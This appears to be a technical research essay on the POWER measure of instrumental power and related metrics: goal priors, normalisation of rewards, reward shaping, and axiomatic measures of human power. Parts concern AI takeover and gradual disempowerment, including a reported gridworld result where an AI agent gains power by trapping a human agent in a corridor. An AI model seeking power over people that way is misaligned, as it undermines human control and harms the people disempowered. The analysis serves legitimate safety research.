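In the lottery, POWER and optimality probability agree. If the agent knows its goal and must choose between A and B before the coin toss, A is better for 55% of goals under even draws. When one outcome in ten is good, B is better for 33% of goals, A is better for 18%, and they tie for the rest.

POWER and a count of the goals that favor each option can disagree when one option is better under few goals but by a large margin, because POWER averages value over goals and the count ignores margins. Suppose one dead end is worth 0.2 under every goal, and another is worth 1 under a quarter of goals and 0 under the rest. The second has more POWER (0.25 against 0.2), but the first is better under three quarters of goals.

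Turner and colleagues' example with the moves north and north-east has the same structure. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, north leads to more POWER but is a detour for two thirds of goals. For the remaining third, only north can reach the best ending, and its gain over north-east is the difference between the best and second-best of three draws, which averages 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Delay barely reduces a patient agent's average reward, so north's total advantage is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is the difference between the two POWER values, 3/4 and 2/3.

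The count gives a tiny loss from delay the same weight as a gain of 1/4. Turner and colleagues compare optimality probability to a median and POWER to a mean.

Changing the shape of the prior doesn't change this count as long as the rewards are IID and ties have probability zero, but it does change north's advantage in POWER. North leads to 49% more POWER than north-east when each ending is worth 1 with probability 0.01, but less than 1% more when that probability is 0.9, though both of these priors allow ties. Predicting which move an agent will probably make requires the count, while the average is more useful for choosing a position before learning the goal.

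### Training agents on random rewards

Some machine-learning researchers average over unknown goals because their agents must learn about a world before knowing their task. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward function only after this training and has to act well without training further. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define the aim as maximising average return over the test tasks, whose distribution is unknown during training. Some methods train on random rewards instead, hoping to cover those tasks. Functional Reward Encoding, for example, mixes goals of reaching a state with linear reward functions and the outputs of random neural networks. Di Ventura and colleagues warn that how well such agents generalise depends critically on the prior over rewards.

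In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) works out what such an agent should do under a known prior. With unlimited memory, the agent could store the best policy for every reward function, and its score would be the average optimal value, from which POWER is calculated. In practice, the agent compresses each reward function into a short list of numbers, z, so many reward functions share the same z and policy. Because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, the best policy for each z is optimal for the average of the reward functions that share it.

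That average depends on the prior. Ollivier studies four, in which ρ(s) is the share of the training data that comes from state s.

| Prior | How it produces a reward function |
|---|---|
| White noise | An independent normal draw for each state, with variance 1/ρ(s) |
| Dirichlet | Normal draws that tend to give successive states similar rewards |
| Random goal-reaching | One state, picked with probability ρ(s), gets reward 1/ρ(s); the rest get 0 |
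| Scattered rewards | Several goal-reaching rewards added together with random weights, some possibly negative |

White noise is an IID prior only if the data covers every state equally. A state that makes up 1% of the data gets rewards with a standard deviation of 10, while one that makes up 25% gets a standard deviation of 2. The prior therefore depends on how often the agent visited each state while collecting data. Scattered rewards reduce to goal-reaching when there is one positive goal, and they approach white noise as the number of goals grows if the weights are normally distributed and suitably scaled.

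The average reward function for a given z explains why following the best policy for a reward's projection onto known features is optimal under white noise but not, in general, under random goal-reaching. For example, take three states that are equally common in the data, and let the agent go straight to any of them and stay. It has one feature, φ, with values 1, 2 and 3. The projection is zφ, where

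z = (r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃)/14.

Under white noise, the average of all reward functions with a given z is exactly zφ. The parts of the reward that z leaves out are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The agent should go to state 3 if z is positive and to state 1 if it is negative, the same choice the projection gives.

Under random goal-reaching, the goal state has reward 3 and the others have 0, so z is 3/14, 6/14 or 9/14 depending on which state is the goal. All three values are positive, so the projection always sends the agent to state 3, which is right for only one of the three goals. But each goal has a different z, so a policy trained for this prior would be right every time. Ollivier's more general counterexample covers any features that take a different value at each state.

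The prior also affects which features are worth learning. Ollivier shows that if a patient agent can reach every state and stay there, the best single feature under any Gaussian prior, including white noise, is non-zero at only two states. The agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward. In the three-state example, its average reward under white noise is 0.98 per step, against 0.37 with the feature that runs from 1 to 3. The two-state feature is poor for reaching random goals in a world of ten states, because it gives the same z for eight of the ten goals. A feature with a different value at every state would distinguish them all.

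Ollivier takes such narrow features as a sign that a Gaussian prior may not match the tasks people care about. Methods can also rely on a prior without stating one. VISR, an earlier method, learns features that reveal which policy the agent is following. Ollivier finds that VISR maximises average performance under a white-noise prior, apart from its normalisation, although its designers derived it differently.

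Ollivier's companion paper, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, finds that the same features are best under three quite different priors, but this result depends on a strong penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty means that the agent changes its behaviour only slightly, and its gain from knowing the reward is approximately quadratic in the reward. The average gain then depends only on the averages of r(s)² and of r(s)r(s′), which are the same under white noise and random goal-reaching. An agent that is free to go straight to the best state receives the maximum reward, and the average of a maximum depends on the whole shape of the distribution. The agreement between priors is therefore good evidence about agents that stay close to the reference policy, but POWER assumes an agent with no such restriction.

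### Mixing priors

As a remedy, Ollivier suggests training on several kinds of prior at once, though how much this helps is still unclear. Average performance is linear in the prior, so training can simply alternate between priors. POWER is also linear in the prior. If a share w of goals comes from one prior and the rest from another, a state's POWER is w times its POWER under the first plus (1 − w) times its POWER under the second. In the lottery, someone unsure whether rewards are even or are worth 1 with probability 0.1 should rank A first only if they give the even prior more than about 66% of the weight.

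Gladstone AI used mixtures of this kind in 2022 to study two agents at once, and later released its code as POWERplay. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) describes the set-up, in which one agent represents a human, the other represents a powerful AI, and both move around a grid. The human agent learns a best policy for each of many reward functions in a fixed environment. The researchers then freeze those policies and train the AI agent against them, using reward functions of its own. Each agent's POWER is an average over pairs of reward functions, one for each agent.

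The researchers always drew each agent's rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, so they did not test the effect of the prior's shape. They varied how the two agents' rewards were related. On a 3 × 3 grid, agents with identical rewards had identical POWER in every state. With independent rewards, the correlation between their POWER across states was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. They then gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation in POWER stayed negative until that probability reached about 0.2.

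With independent rewards in a larger maze of 31 cells, the correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). When the agents could not share a cell, both correlations were −0.45. Short-sighted agents both did worse when next to each other, which brought their interests slightly closer. The far-sighted AI agent gained from positions where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

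Harris and simonsdsuo describe agents with unrelated goals as misaligned by default. The trials in which agents could share a cell are weak evidence for this, because neither agent could get in the other's way. The human agent's POWER was still 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction. This difference could arise only because each reward depended on both agents' positions, so the human agent's goals were partly about where the AI agent stood. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own cell, its POWER would also have depended only on that cell, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all 961 pairs of positions would have been exactly zero.

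## The scale on which each goal is measured

Harris and simonsdsuo drew every reward from the range 0 to 1, so no single goal could dominate their averages. Goals that come from different people or designers have no such common scale. One designer may score outcomes from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1,000, but the larger numbers don't mean that more is at stake.

Multiplying a goal's rewards by a positive number k multiplies every policy's value by k. The goal's best policies stay the same, but the goal counts k times as much in POWER's average. Multiplying different goals by different numbers can therefore reverse a ranking of states, while multiplying every goal by the same k changes no ranking. Adding a constant to all of a goal's rewards also changes no ranking, even if each goal gets a different constant, because it raises that goal's contribution equally at every state.

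For example, let a quarter of the goals concern a variable X, with 10 to gain from setting it correctly. The rest concern Y, with 1 to gain. Option A gives the agent control of X only, and option B gives it control of Y only. The average gains are

A: 1/4 · 10 = 2.5

B: 3/4 · 1 = 0.75.

If each goal is rescaled to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, A falls to 0.25 and B stays at 0.75, so B leads. On either scale, A is better for a quarter of the goals and B for three quarters.

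### Which outcomes set the scale

A scale from 0 to 1 needs a worst and a best outcome. The measure becomes useless if these are the worst and best that the agent can attain from the state whose power is being measured. Suppose all rewards are positive and the modeller divides each goal's rewards by the optimal value at that state. The new optimal value is V\*(s)/V\*(s) = 1 for every goal, so the average is 1 in the dead end, in both rooms and everywhere else. A prisoner would have as much power as anyone, because the prisoner's result for each goal would be compared only with the best a prisoner can do.

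The scale therefore has to be the same for all the states being compared. The worst and best outcomes in the whole world can set the ends of such a scale, but then the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose the world contains a place C where the agent could gain 10 under each Y goal. The gain of 1 at B is now a tenth of the range, so B's score drops from 0.75 to 0.075. A still scores 0.25, so it now ranks above B even though neither option has changed.

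Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act under moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might weight each theory by its probability, but the theories have no common unit. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish "narrow" methods, which set a new scale for each decision, from "broad" ones, which set one scale across all the decisions a person might face. They prefer broad methods because narrow ones can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Narrow methods also cannot treat a decision as more important for one theory than another, even though whether to tell a lie may matter much more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian.

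### Range and variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare methods that each make one statistic equal across theories. Range normalization equalizes the difference in value between the best and worst options. Variance normalization equalizes the variance, which measures how widely the values of all the options spread around their average.

These scales can rank A and B in opposite orders. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted outcomes. The same single outcome satisfies every X goal, and 50 others satisfy the Y goals. If a goal gives a reward of 1 in a share p of outcomes and 0 elsewhere, its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is √(p(1 − p)). That is about 0.0995 for the X goals and 0.5 for the Y goals. Dividing each goal's rewards by its standard deviation makes the stakes about 10.05 for the X goals and 2 for the Y goals, which gives more influence to goals that few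 outcomes satisfy.

| Scaling | Stake of each X goal | Stake of each Y goal | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal range | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Equal variance | 10.05 | 2 | 2.51 | 1.5 |
| Equal variance, X outcome split into 99 versions | 2 | 2.30 | 0.5 | 1.73 |

In the last row, the modeller has split the outcome that satisfies the X goals into 99 versions that differ only in some detail, such as dust. The X goals now succeed in 99 of 198 outcomes, and B leads again. Such splitting doesn't affect range normalization, which uses only the extremes. Variance normalization needs a weight for every outcome, which brings back the problem of how finely to divide them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting options by the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign before learning anything about the world.

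One objection to range normalization involves a person who gives 1% probability to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save the person's family. Range normalization treats breaking the ban as being as bad as falling from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Saving the family counts for only a tiny part of that scale, so by this method the person should tell the truth, even if the ban's probability were only 0.000001%.

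Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories with equal probability should have equal influence. A theory that values all options alike has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. Equal influence then requires equal variance if distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, and equal range if it is the largest difference in value on any one option. They also consider measuring influence by voting power. If this counts only how often a little extra probability for a theory would change the decision, it supports equalising the average difference between pairs of options. If it also counts how much better the new decision is according to the theory, it again supports equalising variance, which they tentatively prefer.

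*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the project, gives a less confident assessment, calling the work in a certain sense a failure because no method was clearly best. It also notes that no reasonable normalization can be independent of irrelevant alternatives. By "reasonable", the post means that no single theory dictates the result and that the method never picks an option when another is better for some theories and worse for none. Place C, which reversed the ranking of A and B, is an example of an irrelevant alternative.

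It is debatable whether every theory should have equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. This objection has some force for measures of power too. A person may slightly prefer tea to coffee but care enormously about a child's safety. Scaling both goals from 0 to 1 makes control over the drink count as much as control over the child's safety.

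### Why choices do not reveal the stakes

One might hope to learn the true stakes from what people choose, and economists have studied a close relative of POWER for this purpose. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers a person who chooses a set of options now and will pick one of them later. Such a person may strictly prefer having both of two options to having either alone. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends this work. Its example is a diner who commits to a menu several months before a dinner, without knowing what they will want that night.

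Kreps showed that, under weak conditions, the diner ranks menus as if by adding up the best each menu offers under every possible future taste. With explicit probabilities, the value of a menu x is

V(x) = Σₛ μ(s) · max over b in x of U(b, s),

where s is a possible taste, μ(s) is its probability, and U(b, s) is the utility of dish b under that taste. Average optimal value has the same form. The menu corresponds to the lists of discounted visits available from a state, the tastes to reward functions, and μ to the goal prior.

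The probability and the utility of each taste enter the formula only as a product:

μ(s) · max 2U(b, s) = 2μ(s) · max U(b, s).

Doubling a taste's utility therefore has the same effect as doubling its weight. The weights may no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total doesn't change any ranking. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, gives the general rule that every menu keeps its value if we replace the old probabilities with any others that are also above zero and multiply each taste's utility by its old probability divided by its new one.

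In the X and Y example, the X goals could have probability 10/13 instead of 1/4, with 3.25 at stake under every goal. A would still score 10/13 · 3.25 = 2.5, and B would still score 3/13 · 3.25 = 0.75. Every other option would also keep its score, so no choice between options could show which description is right. But range normalization puts B ahead by 0.75 to 0.25 under the original description, and A ahead by 0.77 to 0.23 under the new one. Range normalization therefore makes sense only if the probabilities have a meaning independent of the stakes.

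In Kreps's setting, a ranking of menus doesn't determine even the list of possible tastes. Suppose a diner chooses among fish, pasta and soup and always prefers a longer menu. Perhaps the diner expects to want exactly one dish, worth 1, with each dish equally likely to be the one. Or the diner may expect to have a first, second and third choice, worth 2, 1 and 0, in one of three equally likely orders: fish–pasta–soup, pasta–soup–fish or soup–fish–pasta. Adding up the utility of the best available dish under each possible taste gives menus of one, two and three dishes values of 1, 2 and 3 in the first case and 3, 5 and 6 in the second, so both lists of tastes produce the same ranking.

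Dekel and colleagues separate such cases by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu has fish and an even lottery between pasta and soup. Adding an even lottery between fish and soup never improves the menu in the first case, but in the second it raises the best utility from 1 to 1.5 under the order soup–fish–pasta. They prove that such choices identify the list of tastes, provided each taste follows the usual rules for comparing lotteries. The choices don't identify the tastes' probabilities, which Dekel and colleagues call meaningless in a footnote to the 2001 paper because rescaling the utilities can always change them. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) later corrected that paper's conditions for adding across tastes, one of which was too weak.

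Identifying them requires something that has the same value under every taste. Dekel and colleagues suggest money. If the diner values a dollar equally whichever dish they turn out to want, each taste's stakes can be expressed in dollars. In measures of human power, the probability of attaining a goal can serve as the common scale.

Sadowski uses a public signal instead. A retailer will learn whether demand is high or low, but a contract can depend only on whether consumer confidence is high or low. Suppose the two levels of confidence are equally likely and that, for the retailer when demand is high, a 10-point increase in the chance of getting a large order under high confidence is worth as much as a 20-point increase under low confidence. The gain from the large order is the same at either level of confidence, so high demand must be twice as likely under high confidence as under low. If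 a similar comparison shows that low demand is half as likely under high confidence as under low, the probability of high demand must be 2/3 under high confidence and 1/3 under low.

This works only if the retailer's profits at each level of demand don't depend on consumer confidence. Sadowski shows that no ranking of contracts by the retailer could refute this assumption. In *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (2014), Sadowski and Krishna identify both utilities and beliefs in a model where choices continue over time.

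Counting how many people hold each goal would give the prior without looking at their choices between options. The prior is enough to calculate optimality probability, but calculating POWER also requires the stakes, which the count does not provide.

### Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

Rescaling never changes how a single goal ranks two states, but another harmless-looking change can when rewards depend on transitions. In that case, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′.

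Designers often add rewards to guide a learning agent that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. An agent that earns 1 whenever it enters a checkpoint may learn to walk in and out of it forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such bugs. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

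γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition. If the checkpoint has potential 1 and every other state has 0, entering it earns γ and leaving it costs 1. The cost comes one step later, so it also counts as γ, and walking in and out earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens along every path. Starting from s₀, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

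Each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from s by Φ(s). The best policy stays best, but its value changes:

new V\*(s) = V\*(s) − Φ(s).

If two states have optimal values of 5 and 4 and potentials of 2 and 0, shaping changes their values to 3 and 4, which reverses their ranking. An agent choosing which of the two to enter would still make the same choice. Suppose it starts in a state with potential 0, the moves originally give no reward, and γ = 0.9. Before shaping, moving to the first state is worth 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 and moving to the second is worth 0.9 · 4 = 3.6. After shaping, the move to the first state gives a reward of 0.9 · 2 = 1.8, and what follows is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, for the same total of 4.5. The move to the second is still worth 3.6. The first state's value falls because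 the agent now receives part of the reward when it enters the state.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change optimality probabilities, because it lowers the value of every action at a state by the same amount, the state's potential Φ. It lowers a state's average optimal value by the state's average potential across goals. Since each goal can have its own potentials, a modeller could produce any ranking of states by average optimal value. Setting Φ equal to V\* for every goal would make that average zero at every state.

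Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward can make the agent's policy suboptimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who have certain kinds of partial knowledge about the environment.

Shaping causes less trouble for POWER as originally defined, with rewards on states. A shaped reward usually depends on which state the agent enters next, so most shaped goals cannot be written as rewards on states alone. The problem appears when a modeller puts rewards on transitions instead and averages optimal values over those reward functions.

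### Putting rewards into a standard form

Researchers who train systems to learn people's goals need to compare a learned reward function with the true one. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, but the result looks far from the original. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs look close. Researchers usually convert each reward function to a standard, or canonical, form that removes shaping, and then remove its scale.

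Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a method called EPIC. Its canonical form is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. In effect, it shapes the reward by using the average immediate reward at each state as that state's potential, and then subtracts a constant. EPIC measures the distance between two canonical rewards by their correlation, which ignores scale. Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well the resulting policies would do, even in new environments.

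If rewards depend only on the present state, the formula reduces to γR(s′) − γm, where m is the goal's average reward over states. The optimal value becomes

V\*(s) − R(s) − γm/(1 − γ).

After the rescaling in the definition of POWER, this is the goal's usual contribution to POWER minus m, which is the same at every state and so doesn't change the ranking. POWER's subtraction of the present reward therefore already does what EPIC's first step would do, leaving only the scale to remove. EPIC removes it by using a correlation, which is equivalent to dividing each canonical reward by its standard deviation. For state rewards, this is variance normalization again.

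EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it may evaluate impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data. The paper's method, DARD, instead draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove a third kind of difference. If an action can lead to several states, moving reward from one of those transitions to another leaves every policy's value unchanged, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by such moves, by shaping and by positive scaling. One of their canonical forms uses the value Vᵖ(s) of some fixed reference policy p as the potential. The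 optimal value then becomes

V\*(s) − Vᵖ(s),

which is how much the agent gains from s by choosing well instead of following the reference policy. Finally, they divide the canonical reward by a norm, a measure of its overall size. In their experiments, the resulting distances tracked the worst-case cost of optimising the wrong reward more closely than EPIC or DARD did.

Applying one of these methods before averaging would prevent a modeller from changing the ranking by shaping or rescaling a goal. But the choice of method can change which state counts as more powerful. The table gives an example from the small world, with reward 1 in the dead end and 0 everywhere else. The agent is very patient, all eight states have equal weight, and the reference policy chooses at random. The table omits division by a norm because it cannot change the order when there is only one goal.

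| State | Score with EPIC's form | Score relative to the random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7/8 | 2/3 |
| Dead end | 7/8 | 0 |
| Right room | −1/8 | 0 |

EPIC's form keeps the dead end far above the right room. The form with a reference policy makes them tie, because the agent's choices don't affect the goal in either place. This may suit someone who thinks power requires having a choice, but the scores then depend on the reference policy. If that policy always goes to the dead end, the start also scores 0.

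These methods also leave the goal prior unchanged, and they make goals comparable only by giving them all the same size. Skalse and colleagues allow any norm as the measure of size, because in a finite world switching norms changes their distances between reward functions by at most a constant factor. Such a change matters little when comparing two reward functions, but it can reverse a ranking of options based on an average over goals. Switching from equal range to equal variance made the X goals' stakes about five times larger relative to the Y goals', and any factor above three is enough to put A first.

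## Measures of human power built on a list of goals

If a person either attains or misses each goal, and a measure of power uses only the probability of attaining each one, the goals are all on the same scale and don't need to be normalised. Researchers have recently built measures of human power this way, mainly because they worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over work that used to depend on them.

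### Why measure the power people keep

Governments have had to serve their citizens partly because they needed their work, taxes and cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this pressure weakens as AI systems replace people, even if nobody plans it and every system does what its user asked. They want to detect this loss of influence early, but much of society has no outside reference point for measuring it. They propose indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. All of these could rise while people got more of what they wanted. The paper leaves open how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

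The two can look alike from outside. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Such a team still includes a person, but its work may no longer express the values that people working alone would have put into it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have ceded their authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

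One way to define a person's loss of power is to measure it against their initial goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) takes the value a person could have attained without an AI adviser and subtracts the value they can now expect, judging both by the person's initial utility function. This requires knowing that function, and the paper leaves changes in the person's goals to future work. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that it is hard to find a principled distinction between good advice and brainwashing. Using a list of goals that a person might have avoids the need to find out which goals they actually have.

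### Capability for one goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop such a measure. They intend it as an objective for a robot as well as a gauge, so the robot itself computes it from a model of the world. A goal is a set of states, namely those in which some proposition is true, such as "I have a job". The robot doesn't estimate which goal a person has. It has a model of how the person would act under each goal, and works out the person's capability C(s, g) to attain goal g from state s:

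- C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g;
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g;
- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state.

Capability is therefore the discounted probability of reaching the goal. If a person needs two steps and succeeds 80% of the time, their capability at γ = 0.9 is 0.81 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

Unlike optimal value, capability doesn't assume that the person finds the best policy. If only one action leads to an ending and the person would never find it, their capability for that ending is near zero.

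Heitzig and Potham derive the recursion from six axioms. The axioms require, among other things, that capability depend only on the probabilities of trajectories and that it be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal. The axioms leave two functions undetermined. For these, they choose the simplest functions that fit, and call this choice pragmatic.

### From capabilities to bits

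A person's individual power in state s adds up their capabilities over the whole goal family, after raising each to a power ζ greater than 1:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

Someone who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so a free choice between two goals gives 1 bit. Seven axioms lead to this formula.

| Axiom | What it requires | Effect on the formula |
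|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Power depends on how many goals have each capability, not on which goals they are | Every goal enters in the same way |
| Monotonicity | Raising any capability raises power, without jumps | Each contribution increases with capability |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which ranks higher | The contributions add up |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with zero capability changes nothing | Zero capability contributes zero |
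| Reliability | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Contributions grow faster than capability |
| Delay | Discounting all capabilities alike changes no ranking | Each contribution is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Composition | Power adds up across unrelated games | The total goes inside a logarithm |

The logarithm comes from the last row. If two games don't interact, the capability to attain a goal in both is the product of the separate capabilities. The sums for the two games therefore multiply, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum.

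The axiom on unreachable goals distinguishes this measure, which is a sum over goals, from an average. Adding a goal that nobody can attain lowers an average but leaves the sum unchanged. But a goal that is unreachable from one state may be reachable from another, so adding it can still change how the two states rank.

The list must also meet a condition called coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The person's present state then always satisfies some goal, so the sum is at least 1 and power is never negative. POWER, by contrast, subtracts the reward of the present state. Coverage barely restricts what goes on the list. A list with the single goal "the world is in some state or other" meets the condition and gives everyone 0 bits of power in every state.

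The exponent ζ determines how much reliability counts. In the earlier example, option A offers a choice of two certain outcomes, and option B is a coin toss that gives either one fixed outcome or a choice of four. If each outcome is a goal and we ignore discounting, A's sum is 2 and B's is 5 · (1/2)^ζ. B has the larger sum when ζ is below about 1.32, and A does above that. With ζ = 2, A has 1 bit of power and B has 0.32.

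Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. Suppose the goals are k different outcomes. A person who can bring about any of them scores log₂ k bits. If the outcome is uniformly random whatever the person does, each capability is 1/k and the score is (1 − ζ) · log₂ k. With ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, so the two scores are equally far from zero. The argument works only if the list leaves out the starting state, since coverage would rule out negative scores.

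The exponent ζ also affects how many options a robot should offer. People make more mistakes when they have many options, and these mistakes lower every capability. In one model of these mistakes, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the action that serves their goal. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

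*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) contains an earlier version of the measure. The formula for individual power is the same, but Heitzig and Potham chose part of its form for convenience instead of deriving it all from axioms. They tested it in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal, and the list of possible goals contained every open cell. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This result depended on the list, because unlocking the door would have put no further goal within reach if the list had contained only cells on the person's side.

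### What the range from 0 to 1 assumes

Because capability can't exceed 1, no single goal can dominate the total, however much a person cares about it. Heitzig and Potham present this as protection against "utility monsters", whose utilities would outweigh everyone else's. The scale is also more stable than range normalization, because missing a goal counts as 0 and attaining it immediately counts as 1, regardless of which other places exist.

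The drawback, as with range normalization, is that every goal counts equally. Goals must also be all or nothing, which is awkward for something like income. A modeller could split income into ten goals, such as earning at least 20,000 a year, at least 30,000, and so on up to 110,000. But a person who is certain to earn 110,000 satisfies all ten, and so scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, without having any choice. The relative importance of goals now depends on how many entries they have on the list instead of the size of their rewards.

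### One goal under three names

Suppose one state secures a home and another secures an education, and neither offers anything else. If the goals are "home" and "education", each state satisfies one goal, so both score log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the modeller replaces "home" with "has a roof overhead", "has a postal address" and "sleeps indoors", the first state satisfies all three and scores log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, while the second still scores 0.

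Neutrality doesn't prevent this, because it only requires that each entry count equally. Treating goals as sets of states removes exact duplicates, since two propositions that are true in the same states define the same set. It doesn't remove these three, because they aren't true in all the same states. Someone in a hotel, for example, has a roof but may have no postal address. Listing a goal three times has the same effect as giving it three times the weight, so counting entries equally is still a way of weighting goals.

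Listing every possible proposition as a goal does not avoid the problem. With ten possible final outcomes, there are 1,023 non-empty sets of outcomes, each of which can be a goal. A person stuck with one outcome satisfies the 512 sets that contain it and scores 9 bits. A person who can choose any of the ten can attain all 1,023 goals and scores just under 10 bits. If the list contained only the ten single outcomes, their scores would be 0 and 3.3 bits. Both lists rank the two people in the same order, but on the longer list, the person with a free choice scores less than one bit more than the person with none.

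The sizes of scores matter because Heitzig and Potham also compare people. They combine individual scores into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose Ana and Ben can each attain either of two goals for certain, and ξ = 1. Each contributes 1/2 to the sum, which the robot wants to make small. If the robot can open up a third goal for one of them, it has no reason to favour either. Now suppose the list contains two versions of every goal of Ana's. Ana appears to have four goals and contributes only 1/4. A third goal would lower Ana's contribution by 1/12 and Ben's by 1/6, so a robot that maximises P helps Ben. Ana loses out because of how someone worded the list.

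### Letting the world model supply the list

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, or be much broader, and that this could distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. In an appendix, they suggest removing the separate choice of goals by making every state of the world model a goal. If the states form a tree and the person's way of pursuing a distant state breaks down into single steps, power follows a recursion:

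2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ · Σ Pr(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′).

Pr(s′) is the probability of arriving in s′ when the person aims for it, and the 1 stands for the present state. The same formula works when the states don't form a tree, but each goal is a finite continuation of the trajectory so far. The recursion also takes less computation, because the robot no longer has to go through the goals one by one.

Using single states as goals replaces the choice of goals with the choice of states. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham advised against single-state goals, partly because the resulting family would behave badly when someone refined the world model. For example, without discounting, five dust patterns give the bare room log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, and three pieces of furniture give the workshop log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the model leaves out dust, the bare room drops to 1 bit and the workshop scores higher.

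The recursion also gives power to people who have no choices, because capability measures whether a person would reach a goal if they pursued it, but not whether they would have reached it anyway. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, a prisoner who must pass through ten more states in a fixed order has 2.25 bits of power, since each state is a goal the prisoner is certain to reach. Someone who can choose one of four final states on the next step has only 2.08 bits.

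### Goals about whole trajectories

This form of capability also depends only on reaching a goal, not on being able to stay there. In the small world described at the start, the right room had more POWER than the left because an agent there can stay upstairs. If the goals are single states, the two rooms score the same, because from either lower state the agent already satisfies one goal and can reach another in one step. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, that score is log₂ 1.81, or 0.86 bits.

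Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can distinguish the rooms because their goals are sets of trajectories, such as "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" and "never enter the room". A goal of spending two steps in a row upstairs is attainable on the right but not on the left. Adding a version of this goal for each room would raise the right room's score to 1.30 bits and leave the left's at 0.86. Sets of states would give the same result if each state included its history, but goals about trajectories are easier to compare with measures of information.

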